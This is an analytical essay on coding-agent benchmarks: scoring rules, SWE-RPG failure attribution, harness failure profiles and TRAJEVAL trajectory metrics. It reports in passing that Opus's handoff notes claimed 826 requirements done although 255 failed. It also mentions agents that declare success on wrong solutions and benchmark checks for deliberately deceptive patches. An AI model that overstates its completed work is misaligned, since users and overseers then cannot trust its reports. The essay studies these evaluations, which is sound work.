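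All-or-nothing scoring is also much more sensitive to bad tests. If each assignment has 50 tests, and each test has an independent 2% chance of rejecting correct work, only 36% of assignments ($0.98^{50}$) would have no bad tests. A correct solution would fail the other 64%. With partial credit, a correct solution would lose 2% of its score on average.

A user who wants to put the code straight into a product needs the completion rate. Partial work can still save time for someone who plans to finish the job, if they know what is missing. In its handoff notes, Opus reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them failed their tests, so the user would have to check them all. The share of tests passed does not show how much work remains either, since the last failing test may require a redesign.

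Partial credit can even give a higher score to an agent that does nothing than to agents that attempt the task. In *Take It From Here*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to take over existing projects and make a requested change. When the agents had a correct statement of what the project should now do, 96% of their results built successfully and 91% passed the regression tests, but only 9% passed the tests for the requested change. The complete-delivery rate was 8%. The paper reports these figures separately, but a benchmark that averaged the three checks would give the agents about 65%. An agent that left a working project untouched would get 67%, because it would still build and pass its regression tests.

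Some newer benchmarks guard against this. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) gives partial credit but calibrates each of its 100 tasks so that an untouched project scores zero. It also blocks solutions with certain failures that would make a maintainer refuse to merge them. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) similarly adds up weighted criteria but gives zero to any solution that fails a blocking one. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents, but the rule is sensible. A solution can lose a few points for a minor flaw, but good marks elsewhere can't make up for a fatal one.

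Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest average score on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 67.3%, but that is not the share of tasks it completed. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. Pigott selected the tasks for their difficulty, so these figures don't measure performance on everyday work.

As in the LoLBench results, the choice of scoring rule can change which model wins. In *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, Claude passed 50.7% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra 39.4%, but GPT-5.6 Terra had the higher weighted score, 76.1 against 67.5, because it completed more of the average task. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), which turns SWE-bench issues into work for teams of agents, reports separate scores for fixing the issue, following the required workflow and respecting the constraints set by each part's owner. Its teams completed the workflow far more often than they fixed the issue,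 which a single average would have hidden. Claims about what an agent can deliver unsupervised should lead with the completion rate and include partial scores to show how far the failed attempts got.

### Whether review constraints are just taste

A reviewer's request may reflect only that reviewer's preferences. If so, *SWE-Gate* measures agreement with particular reviewers more than it measures quality. *SWE-Gate* tries to filter out such requests by discarding comments about formatting, naming and documentation, along with any too vague to test. It also rejects constraints that prescribe a particular implementation or seem out of place in the new project.

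The 34% figure is still valid even if some of the constraints were matters of taste, because the agents had the constraint in their instructions, and a user who asks for something wants it done whatever the reason. The objection is stronger against the 49% figure, where agents could only guess the constraint. The maintainers of the project in the task may never have asked for it, since the request came from a review in a different project and the benchmark's designers judged that it would fit.

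The filters also have a drawback. Reviewers care about readability and design, which are hard to test, so a maintainer might still reject a patch that passes both of *SWE-Gate*'s tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) addresses this by having four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written changes. When they asked for corrections, they said whether the main reason was that the change didn't do its job, broke other code, or was of poor quality. This separates malfunctions from complaints about quality, where taste matters most. But with only four reviewers, individual preferences could affect the results considerably, and METR treats their decisions as noisy.

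*ExpertCrowd-SWE* tests its graders for this kind of bias. Nearly half of its tasks come with extra patches that the grader must classify correctly, including alternative, lazy and deliberately deceptive solutions. Before any model is evaluated, this check can expose a grader that rejects a good solution because the grader's author would have written it differently.

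## How SWE-RPG assigns failures to requirements, plans or code

SWE-Gate and SWE-CoWork test agents on requirements that the benchmarks' designers wrote down in advance. Ordinary requests leave many requirements unstated, and SWE-RPG, a benchmark from August 2026, is meant to measure how often this causes agents to fail. It has 163 tasks (113 bug fixes and 50 new features) from 31 Python and Java projects. Zhou and colleagues ran three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with six models each, twice per task, and graded the patches with tests as SWE-bench does. A language model then read each failed run and attributed the failure to the requirements, the plan, the code or something else, such as a timeout.

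### Rebuilding the requirements from the finished fix

To decide whether an agent missed a requirement, the judge has to compare the run with a list of requirements. A merged code change comes with a patch and tests, but rarely with such a list or a plan, so Zhou and colleagues reconstructed both. They gave GPT-5.4 the issue, the repository, the developers' discussion and the merged change, and had it identify what a programmer needed to know that was missing from the issue. It wrote each point as a question and answer in one of six categories, which range from intended behaviour to naming conventions and data structure details. The categories came from interviews with ten software engineers. The average task has between four and five of these points.

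One task comes from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up messy data. A user reported that when OpenRefine imported a TSV file (a table with tabs between the columns), it removed spaces at the start and end of values even with trimming turned off. The user didn't specify what should happen to CSV files, which use commas instead of tabs, but one of the reference requirements is that the fix must affect only TSV files. In the reference plan, the agent should first find the import code that handles TSV files, then turn off automatic trimming in the settings of the library that reads them, which the developers' patch does in two lines.

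GPT-5.4 agents also tested the plans by following them. A coding agent carried out one step at a time, and an evaluator compared the result with the matching part of the developers' patch. If the two weren't equivalent, another agent revised the step. *RACE-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had already provided reference plans for coding tasks, but without this test. An agent also checked that each requirement was supported by the repository and the patch, agreed with the plan and didn't reveal implementation details. Two of SWE-RPG's authors then reviewed every requirement and plan.

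The test shows that a plan is detailed enough to reproduce the developers' solution, but other plans might work equally well. Revising a step until an agent reproduces the patch also tends to add detail. The average plan has two steps and almost 12 constraints, for a patch of 57 lines. To allow for other plans, Zhou and colleagues tell the judge to accept different files, designs and orders of work if they do the same job within the project's constraints.

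### Two harnesses with almost the same pass rate

On average, the agents resolved 31.5% of the tasks. The best combination of harness and model, OpenCode with Kimi K3, resolved 49.7%. Depending on the combination, the judge attributed failure to requirements in 24.5% to 46.0% of runs, to code in 7.4% to 37.4%, and to plans in 5.5% to 17.8%. These are shares of all runs, including the successful ones. Requirements were the largest category of failure for most combinations.

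DeepSeek-V4-Pro had almost the same pass rate in Codex and in Claude Code, but it failed in different ways. The table below converts the published percentages into counts out of 163. Two runs per task should give 326 results for each combination, but every percentage the paper's text gives for a single combination corresponds to a whole number out of 163, which would be very unlikely if the denominator were 326.

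| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | In Codex | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 66 (40.5%) | 64 (39.3%) |
| Requirement failure | 43 (26.4%) | 66 (40.5%) |
| Code failure | 39 (23.9%) | 12 (7.4%) |
| Planning or other failure | 15 (9.2%) | 21 (12.9%) |

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. If we treat the two columns as independent samples, the gap in code failures is about four times its standard error, and the gap in requirement failures is 2.7 times its standard error.

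A developer using Claude Code would start with requirements, which account for two-thirds of its failures. The agent could list the unstated constraints before it edits anything, check how nearby code handles similar cases, or ask the user. Codex has similar numbers of requirements and code failures, so a developer using it could work on requirements and also make the agent run the relevant tests and write new ones before it submits a patch. Fixing every code failure would raise Codex from 66 resolved tasks to 105, but would raise Claude Code only from 64 to 76.

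The gain from better requirements is harder to predict, because the agent would still have to plan and write the code. Of the 97 Claude Code results without a requirement failure, 64 were successes. If the 66 results with a requirement failure succeeded at the same rate once the requirements were repaired, about 44 more tasks would pass.

That estimate may be much too high. Codex had 23 fewer requirement failures than Claude Code but 27 more code failures. It may have understood the requirements of about 23 hard tasks that Claude Code misunderstood, then written faulty code for them. If so, helping Claude Code with the requirements of those tasks might only turn its requirement failures into code failures. Similarly, giving GPT-6 Astra the full requirements didn't help it complete more SWE-CoWork assignments. A task-by-task comparison of the two harnesses would show how many of the 23 tasks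 were requirement failures for Claude Code and code failures for Codex.

### The earliest stage gets the blame

When a failed run goes wrong at more than one stage, SWE-RPG's judge assigns it to the earliest stage that deviated. For example, if an agent overlooks a requirement, plans to edit the wrong function and then makes a mistake in the code, the run counts only as a requirement failure.

Because the rule assigns each failure to the earliest stage with a mistake, the stage report can show more requirement failures than code failures even when agents are equally bad at both. Suppose that agents make mistakes in requirements, planning and code in half of all runs each, and that the mistakes are independent. On average, seven of every eight runs would contain at least one mistake. The rule would assign four of these seven to requirements, two to planning and one to code, so the report would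 show requirement failures at 57% and code failures at 14%. Assigning failures to the latest stage instead would reverse the two figures.

The finding that requirements are the main bottleneck depends partly on the rule. The comparison between Codex and Claude Code is safer because the same rule applied to both. Even there, a run counts as a code failure only if the judge found no earlier deviation, so Claude Code's 12 code failures are a minimum for the number of its runs with faulty code. Many of the 66 runs with requirement failures may also have contained faulty code.

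Blaming the earliest stage is reasonable because if an agent misunderstands what the user wants, even flawless code will fail, and the misunderstanding may cause later mistakes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) also gives precedence to the point where the defect entered, but states that other stages may have contributed. A stage report could allow for this by listing every stage that deviated alongside the one blamed for the failure.

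The argument fails if the earliest deviation did no harm. An agent may misread a requirement at first and correct itself after seeing the code. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) puts runs that succeed despite a mistake in a separate category. In *AgentEval* (2026), a method that searched further back for the cause of a failure made false attributions more than twice as often (14% against 6%). The paper's explanation is that distant faults may have been temporary, or later steps may have made up for them.

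For this reason, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the earliest deviation that led to a failure from the step whose correction would have prevented it. SWE-RPG's rule identifies only a deviation, so evaluators need an experiment to find out whether the step it selects caused the failure.

Zhou and colleagues assigned stages only to unresolved runs. An easy control would be to give the judge successful runs as well, without telling it that they succeeded. If it found missed requirements in 30% of those too, a missed requirement would be weak evidence of why a run failed. Zhou and colleagues measured how many reference points each run covered, but they report the results by harness and not by whether the run succeeded.

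### How far people agree with the judge

Zhou and colleagues compared the labels from the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with human labels on 50 unresolved runs. The judge matched the human consensus on 46 of them (92%). Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for this agreement rate is wide, from roughly 81% to 97%.

Some agreement would occur by chance, especially if one label is very common. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

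$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. SWE-RPG doesn't report it, but even if chance would have produced agreement on half of the 50 runs, 92% would correspond to a kappa of 0.84.

That level of agreement is good for this kind of work. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) had two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, sort 1,100 failed coding runs into five types. The models agreed on 784 runs, a kappa of 0.60. Sonnet 5 then decided the other 316, so the final labels depend heavily on one model's judgement.

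*Failure as a Process* (2026) relies on human review much more than SWE-RPG does. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for 1,184 failed runs of command-line agents, and two people then reviewed each run and decided the final labels. Their agreement on the key labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, though both started from the same draft, which may have increased their agreement. SWE-RPG's check covered an average of fewer than three runs per combination of harness and model, too few to tell whether the judge is equally accurate for every combination.

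Broad categories are also easier to label than narrow ones. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, two model judges reached a kappa of 0.81 on the phase of the first mistake, but only 0.30 on its exact type. This favours SWE-RPG, whose four categories are broad.

Random errors at the rate found in the human check wouldn't explain the contrast between Codex and Claude Code, but systematic errors could. The two harnesses would have equal requirement failures if the judge had wrongly assigned 12 of Claude Code's 99 failures to requirements and 11 of Codex's 97 to something else. Both error rates are within the interval from the human check. Such opposite errors could occur if the harnesses leave different kinds of evidence in their trajectories.

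SWE-RPG's judge also checked how much of each reference plan appeared in the runs. Averaged over the six models, Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to make the change, Codex 65.6% and OpenCode 43.8%. Yet OpenCode had the highest average pass rate of the three, at 33.0%. It may write less about what it intends to do, in which case coverage partly measures how much an agent writes about its plans. If the same is true of requirements, the judge may find more misunderstandings in an agent that explains its reasoning than in one that makes the same mistakes without explaining it.

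### Requirements that nobody could infer

Even perfect agreement between people and the judge wouldn't show that the references are fair, because people who apply the same rule with the same references will repeat the references' flaws. The agent sees the issue and the old code, but the reference requirements come partly from a solution it never saw. Some of these requirements may record choices that the developers could just as well have made differently.

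The OpenRefine requirement passes this test fairly easily, because the user complained only about TSV files and a careful programmer would leave CSV files alone. A reference about a new function's name or the exact form of a data structure is more doubtful. The agent should find the repository's convention if there is one. If there is none and the hidden tests require one particular name, the task is at fault for the failure, as in the SWE-bench tasks whose tests reject correct fixes.

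All three harnesses covered the intended behaviour most reliably and did less well on interfaces, code structure and data structures. Codex covered only 42% of the points about code structure and 42% of those about data. Zhou and colleagues treat the three weaker categories as targets for improvement, and agents may neglect a project's conventions. But developers also make the most arbitrary choices in these categories, so the low figures could also mean that more of the reference requirements can't be inferred.

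SWE-RPG kept only tasks with stable tests and checked by hand that the fail-to-pass tests target the intended behaviour. It used an agent to look for requirements that leak implementation details, then manually reviewed those that remained. Its judge agreed with people on 96% of 50 decisions about whether a run covered a reference point. None of these checks measures whether someone could have inferred a requirement from the issue and the old code alone. A direct test would give engineers only the issue and the old code, ask them to list the unstated requirements, and drop any reference requirement that hardly anyone finds.

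The paper acknowledges that its references and labels rely on language models, and that future work should report how well human annotators agree. It also warns that results from 31 Python and Java projects may not apply to other languages. The agents worked alone and couldn't ask questions, which the paper mentions as another limit. This matters particularly for requirement failures, because in practice an agent could have asked the OpenRefine user about CSV files and received a one-sentence answer.

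Users can also prevent some of these failures. *RealSWE* (2026) finds that real requests are shorter and more casual than benchmark issues, and that agents do better when the request explicitly states the desired behaviour. Making the request more explicit may therefore be the easiest way to fix some requirement failures.

### Failure fingerprints of three harnesses

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, July 2026) went further than SWE-RPG and argued that each harness fails in its own way, whichever model it runs. Vats and Golev ran the harnesses Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands with two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. Each of the six pairs attempted the same 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work, once per task with a 15-minute limit. Pass rates ranged from 38% to 50%. Within each model, the harnesses differed by at most 8 percentage points,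 and most of the differences were indistinguishable from zero.

The failures varied more. Vats and Golev sorted them with fixed rules instead of a judge. They label a run REASON if the agent stopped without formally declaring that it had finished, and VERIFY if it did so but failed the tests. The other labels cover runs that hit the time or turn limit, crashed, or suffered an infrastructure error.

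| Harness and model | REASON | VERIFY | REASON and VERIFY together | Time or turn limit | Crash or infrastructure error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose, Qwen | 20 | 0 | 20 | 4 | 3 |
| Goose, MiniMax | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| OpenCode, Qwen | 15 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| OpenCode, MiniMax | 16 | 0 | 16 | 10 | 2 |
| OpenHands, Qwen | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax | 1 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 8 |

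From these counts, Vats and Golev conclude that Goose stops honestly when it is stuck, that OpenHands accepts plausible but wrong solutions, and that users can trust OpenCode when it reports success. They recommend that leaderboards rank harness-model pairs instead of models and publish a failure vector for each pair, which lists the number of runs in each category. For Goose with Qwen, the vector would be 20 REASON, 0 VERIFY, 3 time limit, 1 turn limit, 2 crashes and 1 infrastructure error. They also recommend reporting tokens per solved task, which differed by a factor of about 40 between Goose and OpenCode.

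The labels don't support all of these conclusions, though publishing the vector is a good idea. A run can count as VERIFY only if the harness records that the agent declared itself finished. OpenHands has a tool for this. OpenCode's current documentation, *Tools*, lists no such tool, and according to Goose's documentation, its loop ends with the model's final reply. If the versions in the study worked the same way, no Goose or OpenCode run could be labelled VERIFY. A run in which the agent wrongly wrote "All done, the tests pass" would count as REASON, just like one in which the agent said it had failed.

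The table's third column of counts avoids this problem by combining the two labels. Goose and OpenCode then look much alike, with 15 to 20 such failures each, while OpenHands remains partly distinct, with only 9 for each model. Goose's profile varies more between models than claimed, because its runs hit a limit 4 times with Qwen and 15 times with MiniMax. OpenCode can't receive the turn-limit label because the study had no way to set a turn limit for it.

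The rules classify some successful runs as failures because they check for errors such as timeouts before checking whether the tests passed. The published pass rates imply 139 successes, but the failure table shows only 133. The other six were probably runs that solved the task and then ran out of time or crashed. A report that includes a failure vector therefore needs to publish the labelling rules with it, and those rules should work for every harness in the comparison.

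### The profile belongs to the pair

In a larger experiment, the same harness failed in different ways with different models. Zhao and colleagues ran six harnesses with three small open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which produced the 1,100 failed runs that the two Claude models labelled. In the SWE-agent harness, 95% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failed runs got stuck in a loop or used up their budget, compared with 35% for GLM-4.7-Flash and 25% for Devstral-Small. The share for Qwen3-Coder-Next also varied by harness, at 51% in OpenCode and 32% in OpenHands.

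These labels also depend on the order of the rules. Reviewers went down a list and used the first type that matched. Loops came before editing the wrong files, so a run that edited the wrong files and then got stuck in a loop would count only as a loop. But the order was the same for all 18 pairs, so it can't easily explain a range from 25% to 95% within one harness. The result supports Vats and Golev's proposal to report each pair separately, but it undermines their claim that the fingerprint belongs to the harness.

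Changing the harness can alter the type of failure without changing the total, as it did for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports a similar case among tool-using agents. In one test, a GLM model in the ZCode harness failed by acting too early in 66% of cases. In the Inspect harness, it acted too early in 29% and took no action in 37%, for the same total of 66%.

A single run per task is a weak basis for a vector, though. Goose with MiniMax hit the turn limit on 8 of 50 tasks, which is compatible with a long-run rate from 8% to 29%. To measure how much results change when the system stays the same, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified and repeated many of the runs. At the median, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness.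 They compared passes and failures, not types of failure, but a vector would need the same control. Each model-harness pair should run at least twice to show how much its vector changes between identical runs.

Liu and Han also traced one pair's failures to a likely cause. With Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of 445 tasks, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. In 34 of its runs, the model's last response was cut off at the length limit, and 33 of those runs failed. Claude Code hit its own limit in 52 runs but prompted the model to continue. Liu and Han then raised OpenCode's limit and reran the 73 tasks on which any first-round run had hit the limit. OpenCode's passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This gain could still be due to chance (p = 0.076), but the length limit is a specific problem that OpenCode's developers could fix.

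## How TRAJEVAL compares an agent's path with the reference patch

SWE-RPG needs a language model to read each failed run and choose a label. *TRAJEVAL* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the label from the overlap between the code the agent handled and the code the reference patch changes.

### From recall to a failure label

TRAJEVAL divides a run into searching for files, reading functions and editing functions. If A is the set of files or functions that the agent handled at a stage, and R is the set that the reference patch changes, then

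$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|}$$

To label a failed run, Kim and colleagues check the three recalls in order and stop at the first one below 0.5.

| Stage | A: what the agent handled | R: what the reference patch changes | Label if recall is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Files it opened | Files | Search failure |
| Read | Functions it saw | Functions | Read failure |
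| Edit | Functions it edited | Functions | Edit-target failure |

If all three recalls are at least 0.5, the run is an edit-quality failure, which means the agent edited at least half of the right functions but the tests still failed.

In one task from Django, a Python framework for websites, the reference patch changes four functions in three files. GPT-5 opened all three files and saw all the functions, so its search and read recalls were both 1. Its edit recall was only 0.33, which makes the run an edit-target failure. Qwen3-32B opened none of the three files, so its run is a search failure. A pass rate counts both runs as failures, but GPT-5 needed help carrying a change through to every place that required it, while Qwen3-32B needed help finding the code. (With four functions, a recall of 0.33 is impossible. TRAJEVAL apparently counted three, perhaps because it merges functions that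 share a name.)

Precision was low for every agent. Agents looked at 17 to 25 times as many functions as the reference patches change, and Kim and colleagues treat the excess as unnecessary. But programmers usually have to read more functions than they change. For *ContextBench* (2026), expert programmers marked the code needed to resolve each of 1,136 issues, an average of 4 files and 20 functions and classes per issue. Those tasks are harder than usual, but the average reference patch in SWE-bench Verified changes only 2.1 functions, so much of the agents' extra reading was probably useful.

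### Capable models find the code and still get it wrong

Kim and colleagues analysed 16,758 trajectories from seven models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models) in three harnesses (SWE-Agent, OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent). The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

For the five strongest models, edit-quality failures made up 61% to 69% of the failures on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-Agent and OpenHands. Of GPT-5's 163 failures in SWE-Agent, 111 were edit-quality failures and only 18 were failures at searching or reading. A developer whose agent fails this way would gain little from better search tools and more from improving how the agent writes and checks its fix. Better search matters much more for the two weakest models. In SWE-Agent, search failures made up 41% of Qwen3-8B's failures and 26% of Qwen3-32B's.

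Other studies have similar results. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents' patches with the reference patches and found that 72% to 81% of the failed patches still changed the right files. In *SWE-Next* (2026), poor patches account for 75.7% of failed runs, but that category includes any run where the expected tests ran and at least one target test failed, so it can include patches in the wrong place.

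TRAJEVAL's edit-quality category is also looser than "edited the right functions" suggests. An agent needs to edit only half of those functions, and the edits don't have to remain in the final patch. Kim and colleagues define the edit stage by the functions changed in the final patch, but their algorithm collects every edit made during the run. In one of their edit-quality examples, the final patch changes only an unrelated file, and in another it contains only a script for reproducing the bug. Both would have been classified as edit-target failures if the algorithm had used only the final patch.

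### A different benchmark gives a different bottleneck

The table shows how GPT-5's failures divide among the four labels.

| Benchmark and harness | Failed runs | Search | Read | Edit-target | Edit-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Agent | 163 | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | 158 | 11.4% | 3.2% | 17.7% | 67.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, LiveSWEAgent | 176 | 5.1% | 11.9% | 15.3% | 67.6% |
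| PolyBench Verified, SWE-Agent | 208 | 18.8% | 41.3% | 8.7% | 31.2% |
| PolyBench Verified, OpenHands | 202 | 19.8% | 36.6% | 9.9% | 33.7% |
| PolyBench Verified, LiveSWEAgent | 239 | 16.7% | 54.8% | 4.6% | 23.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the three harnesses have almost the same share of edit-quality failures. On PolyBench, read failures are the largest category in all three. GPT-5 in SWE-Agent has 7 read failures on SWE-bench Verified and 86 on PolyBench, so a developer who used PolyBench would conclude that the agent mainly needs help finding the right functions.

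Kim and colleagues attribute the shift to projects in several languages, where the relevant code is harder to locate. Part of it could be a measurement problem. TRAJEVAL has to recognise functions in fragments of code, and when its parser fails, it uses text patterns that can miss some constructs. It may then fail to count a function that the agent did read. Comparing read recall in successful PolyBench runs would help settle this, because a low figure would suggest that TRAJEVAL was missing functions.

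The share of read failures can also vary with the harness. For Qwen3-Coder-480B on SWE-bench Verified, read failures are about 10% of all failures in SWE-Agent and OpenHands, but 40% in LiveSWEAgent, which works entirely through shell commands. The model may have read less of the relevant code in LiveSWEAgent, or TRAJEVAL may have detected fewer functions in the shell output.

When agents have to discover a bug by using a program, writing the fix can be the easiest stage. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), 75.4% of runs reached the faulty feature, 50.0% identified the faulty behaviour, 43.8% found its cause and 41.0% passed the target test. About 94% of the runs that found the cause therefore fixed the bug. An LLM judge labelled the first three stages, so those figures are less certain than the test results. Still, a team should build its failure profile from tasks that resemble its own work, because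 reducing the most common type of failure on SWE-bench could do little for an agent that has to find bugs itself.

### What coherence collapse covers

To find out why so many edits failed, Kim and colleagues sorted the 914 edit-quality failures from SWE-Agent on SWE-bench Verified. They sorted them by how closely the agent's edits resembled the reference patch and how many times the agent edited a reference file. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

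| Theme | Failures | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence collapse | 363 (39.7%) | Edits that came close to the reference at some point, or at least three edits that did not |
| Semantic error | 302 (33.0%) | Right lines but wrong logic, or calls to different functions |
| Intra-file mislocalization | 161 (17.6%) | One or two edits with little resemblance to the reference |
| Scope or completeness | 72 (7.9%) | Partial overlap with the lines that the reference removes |
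| Execution gap | 16 (1.8%) | No edit to a reference file |

A later version of the paper takes its title from the term "coherence collapse", which suggests an agent that overwrites its own good work. One run by Qwen3-32B fits this description exactly. Django was creating a length check for text fields that had no maximum length, and the reference patch adds a condition to prevent this. Qwen3-32B made the same change at step 34, which solved the task. Fourteen steps later, it replaced a larger block of code and accidentally deleted a line that stored another setting, which broke the text fields.

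The agent's edits came close to the reference in only 97 of the 363 runs. In the other 266, which Kim and colleagues call "confused thrashing", the agent edited a reference file at least three times without coming close. A run can meet this rule without any good work to lose. In their example, GPT-5 took a wrong approach in its first edit to the reference file and never got closer to the right one. Three edits to a file are also normal when a fix touches several places, so testing the rule requires a control group of successful runs.

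The thrashing label is also much more common in long runs. It applies to 10.5% of the shortest quarter of the 914 runs and 52.9% of the longest quarter, as expected from a rule that counts edits. The share of runs that came close to the reference stays at about 10% to 11%.

Even in this smaller group, an agent may never have had a working fix. In a task from Matplotlib, a plotting library, the reference patch imports the class `FigureBase` instead of `Figure` and changes a type check to use the new name. GPT-5 changed the import correctly but added an error when it later changed the check. Kim and colleagues argue that the import change alone would have been enough, but the check still used the old name, so Python would have raised an error on reaching it.

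A second author labelled 100 of the failures without seeing the rule's results. With the themes merged into three classes, the author and the rule agreed on 90 (kappa 0.80). The author labelled the other 10 as coherence collapse, while the rule assigned them to other classes. This agreement shows that people can apply the definitions consistently, but not that the agents had good work to lose. With modest changes to the rule's thresholds, the share of failures labelled coherence collapse ranges from 36% to 56%. Coherence collapse also isn't always the largest theme, since semantic errors are slightly more common for GPT-5 (34.2% against 33.3%) and on PolyBench (33.9% against 32.3%).

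Intra-file mislocalization includes a sub-type called "wrong function in file", which is odd in a category for runs that edited the right functions. A run can fit both descriptions if the reference patch changes two functions and the agent edited one of them along with a wrong one. But if the reference patch changes only one function, a run's edit recall is either 0 or 1, so every run classed as an edit-quality failure must have edited that function.

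The rule assigns "wrong function" by default to runs with few edits, little resemblance to the reference and no other listed pattern. It never checks which function the agent edited, so an agent that edited the right function in an unusual way would get the label too. The 161 failures in this theme are therefore better treated as unexplained. If all of them were semantic errors, semantic errors would make up 51% of the total and coherence collapse would come second.

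The execution gap contradicts the category more directly, because an agent that never edited a reference file can't have edited half its functions. Kim and colleagues inspected ten such runs from PolyBench and found that the agents had edited a neighbouring module or submitted an empty or unrelated patch. If TRAJEVAL matches functions by name alone, an edit to a function of the same name in another file could explain these cases.

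### Testing the diagnosis

If agents overwrite correct patches, saving those patches should recover some tasks. Among the 97 runs that came close to the reference, Kim and colleagues found 5 with an intermediate edit identical to it except for spacing. All five edits passed the official tests, which was almost certain in advance because the reference patch passes by definition. These cases prove that agents sometimes lose a correct fix, but 5 out of 914 is too few to tell much about how often. Another 25 edits were nearly identical to the reference, but technical problems prevented reliable testing.

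*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) measured how often agents lose a correct patch by testing every distinct patch produced during a run. Across its settings, 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch ended with a broken one. Solve rates in the four settings with the fullest results imply that about 1% to 8% of all failed runs had contained a correct patch at some point. The 97 near-correct runs fall within this second range, at 6% of the failures that Kim and colleagues labelled in SWE-Agent on SWE-bench Verified. Coherence collapse as a whole accounts for 23% of those failures, so most of it probably doesn't involve losing a correct patch. Agents that look for several bugs in one project can also lose earlier fixes, and *SWE-sweep* (2026) reports 42 such runs across four models.

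Kim and colleagues propose a checkpoint that freezes an edit once it passes the tests, and they call it deployable. But their version runs the benchmark's fail-to-pass tests, which an agent doesn't have in practice. The agent would have to rely on tests it finds or writes, and according to *Done, But Still Working* (2026), those often accept faulty patches. When Qwen3.6-27B first passed a test it had chosen, its patch also passed the hidden tests 72% of the time if the agent had run the file or module containing them, and 60% of the time if it had run only its own script.

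Stopping at that point would rarely lose a success, though. Of the runs that passed such a test in one harness, only 2% to 6% had a faulty patch at the time and later reached a correct one. That is close to the share of correct patches that Cim and colleagues saw agents break, so a checkpoint might gain about as many tasks as it loses. It would more dependably lower costs, because in the same four settings, 35% to 60% of the steps in a typical successful run came after the first correct patch.

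The other intervention told the agent when it was looking at relevant code. At first, SWE-Agent used the reference patch to decide when to show this message. GPT-5's pass rate rose by 4.6 percentage points, and Qwen3-Coder-480B's by 2.2. Because real users don't have a reference patch, Kim and colleagues then treated a file as relevant if at least three of the other six models had opened it. With this signal, GPT-5 passed 39 tasks it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously passed. The net gain was 15 tasks, or 3.0 points (p = 0.08). If the signal had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues saw pass rates move by 2.2 to 6.0 points between identical runs, so the gain could easily be noise. Only about half of the files the other models agreed on were in the reference patch, which may explain why the agent also lost tasks.

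Neither version of the message tests coherence collapse, because neither stops an agent from overwriting its work. The first version gives some support to the broader diagnosis. GPT-5 had been failing 34% of the tasks, and telling it that it had found a relevant file helped on only a small share of those tasks. Most of its remaining failures must have had some other cause, and faulty edits are a good candidate.

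Kim and colleagues also use precision and recall to predict each model's pass rate. For SWE-Agent on SWE-bench Verified, the average error is 1.2 percentage points. But they trained a separate predictor for each model and kept the share of successes about equal in the training and test data. Using each model's training pass rate as the prediction would have been at least as accurate, so the small error is weak evidence that the stages explain success.

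### How far the labels depend on the method

Raising the recall threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the edit-quality share for GPT-5 in SWE-Agent from 68.1% to 55.8%. Most of the drop comes from about 19 runs in which the agent opened at least half of the reference files but less than 70% of them, so they count as search failures at the higher threshold. For all five capable models, edit-quality remains the largest category at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with shares from 53% to 72%. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

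Missing runs could matter more for the weak models. The published pass rates imply 1,934 failures for SWE-Agent on SWE-bench Verified, but only 1,607 have labels, probably because TRAJEVAL couldn't read the other trajectories. Qwen3-8B alone is missing 181 of its 434 failures, which raises its apparent pass rate from 13.2% to about 20%. If none of the 181 were edit-quality failures, the share of its failures in that category would fall from 45% to 26%. The main finding is less sensitive to the missing runs, because the share would still be at least 57% for each capable model under the same assumption.

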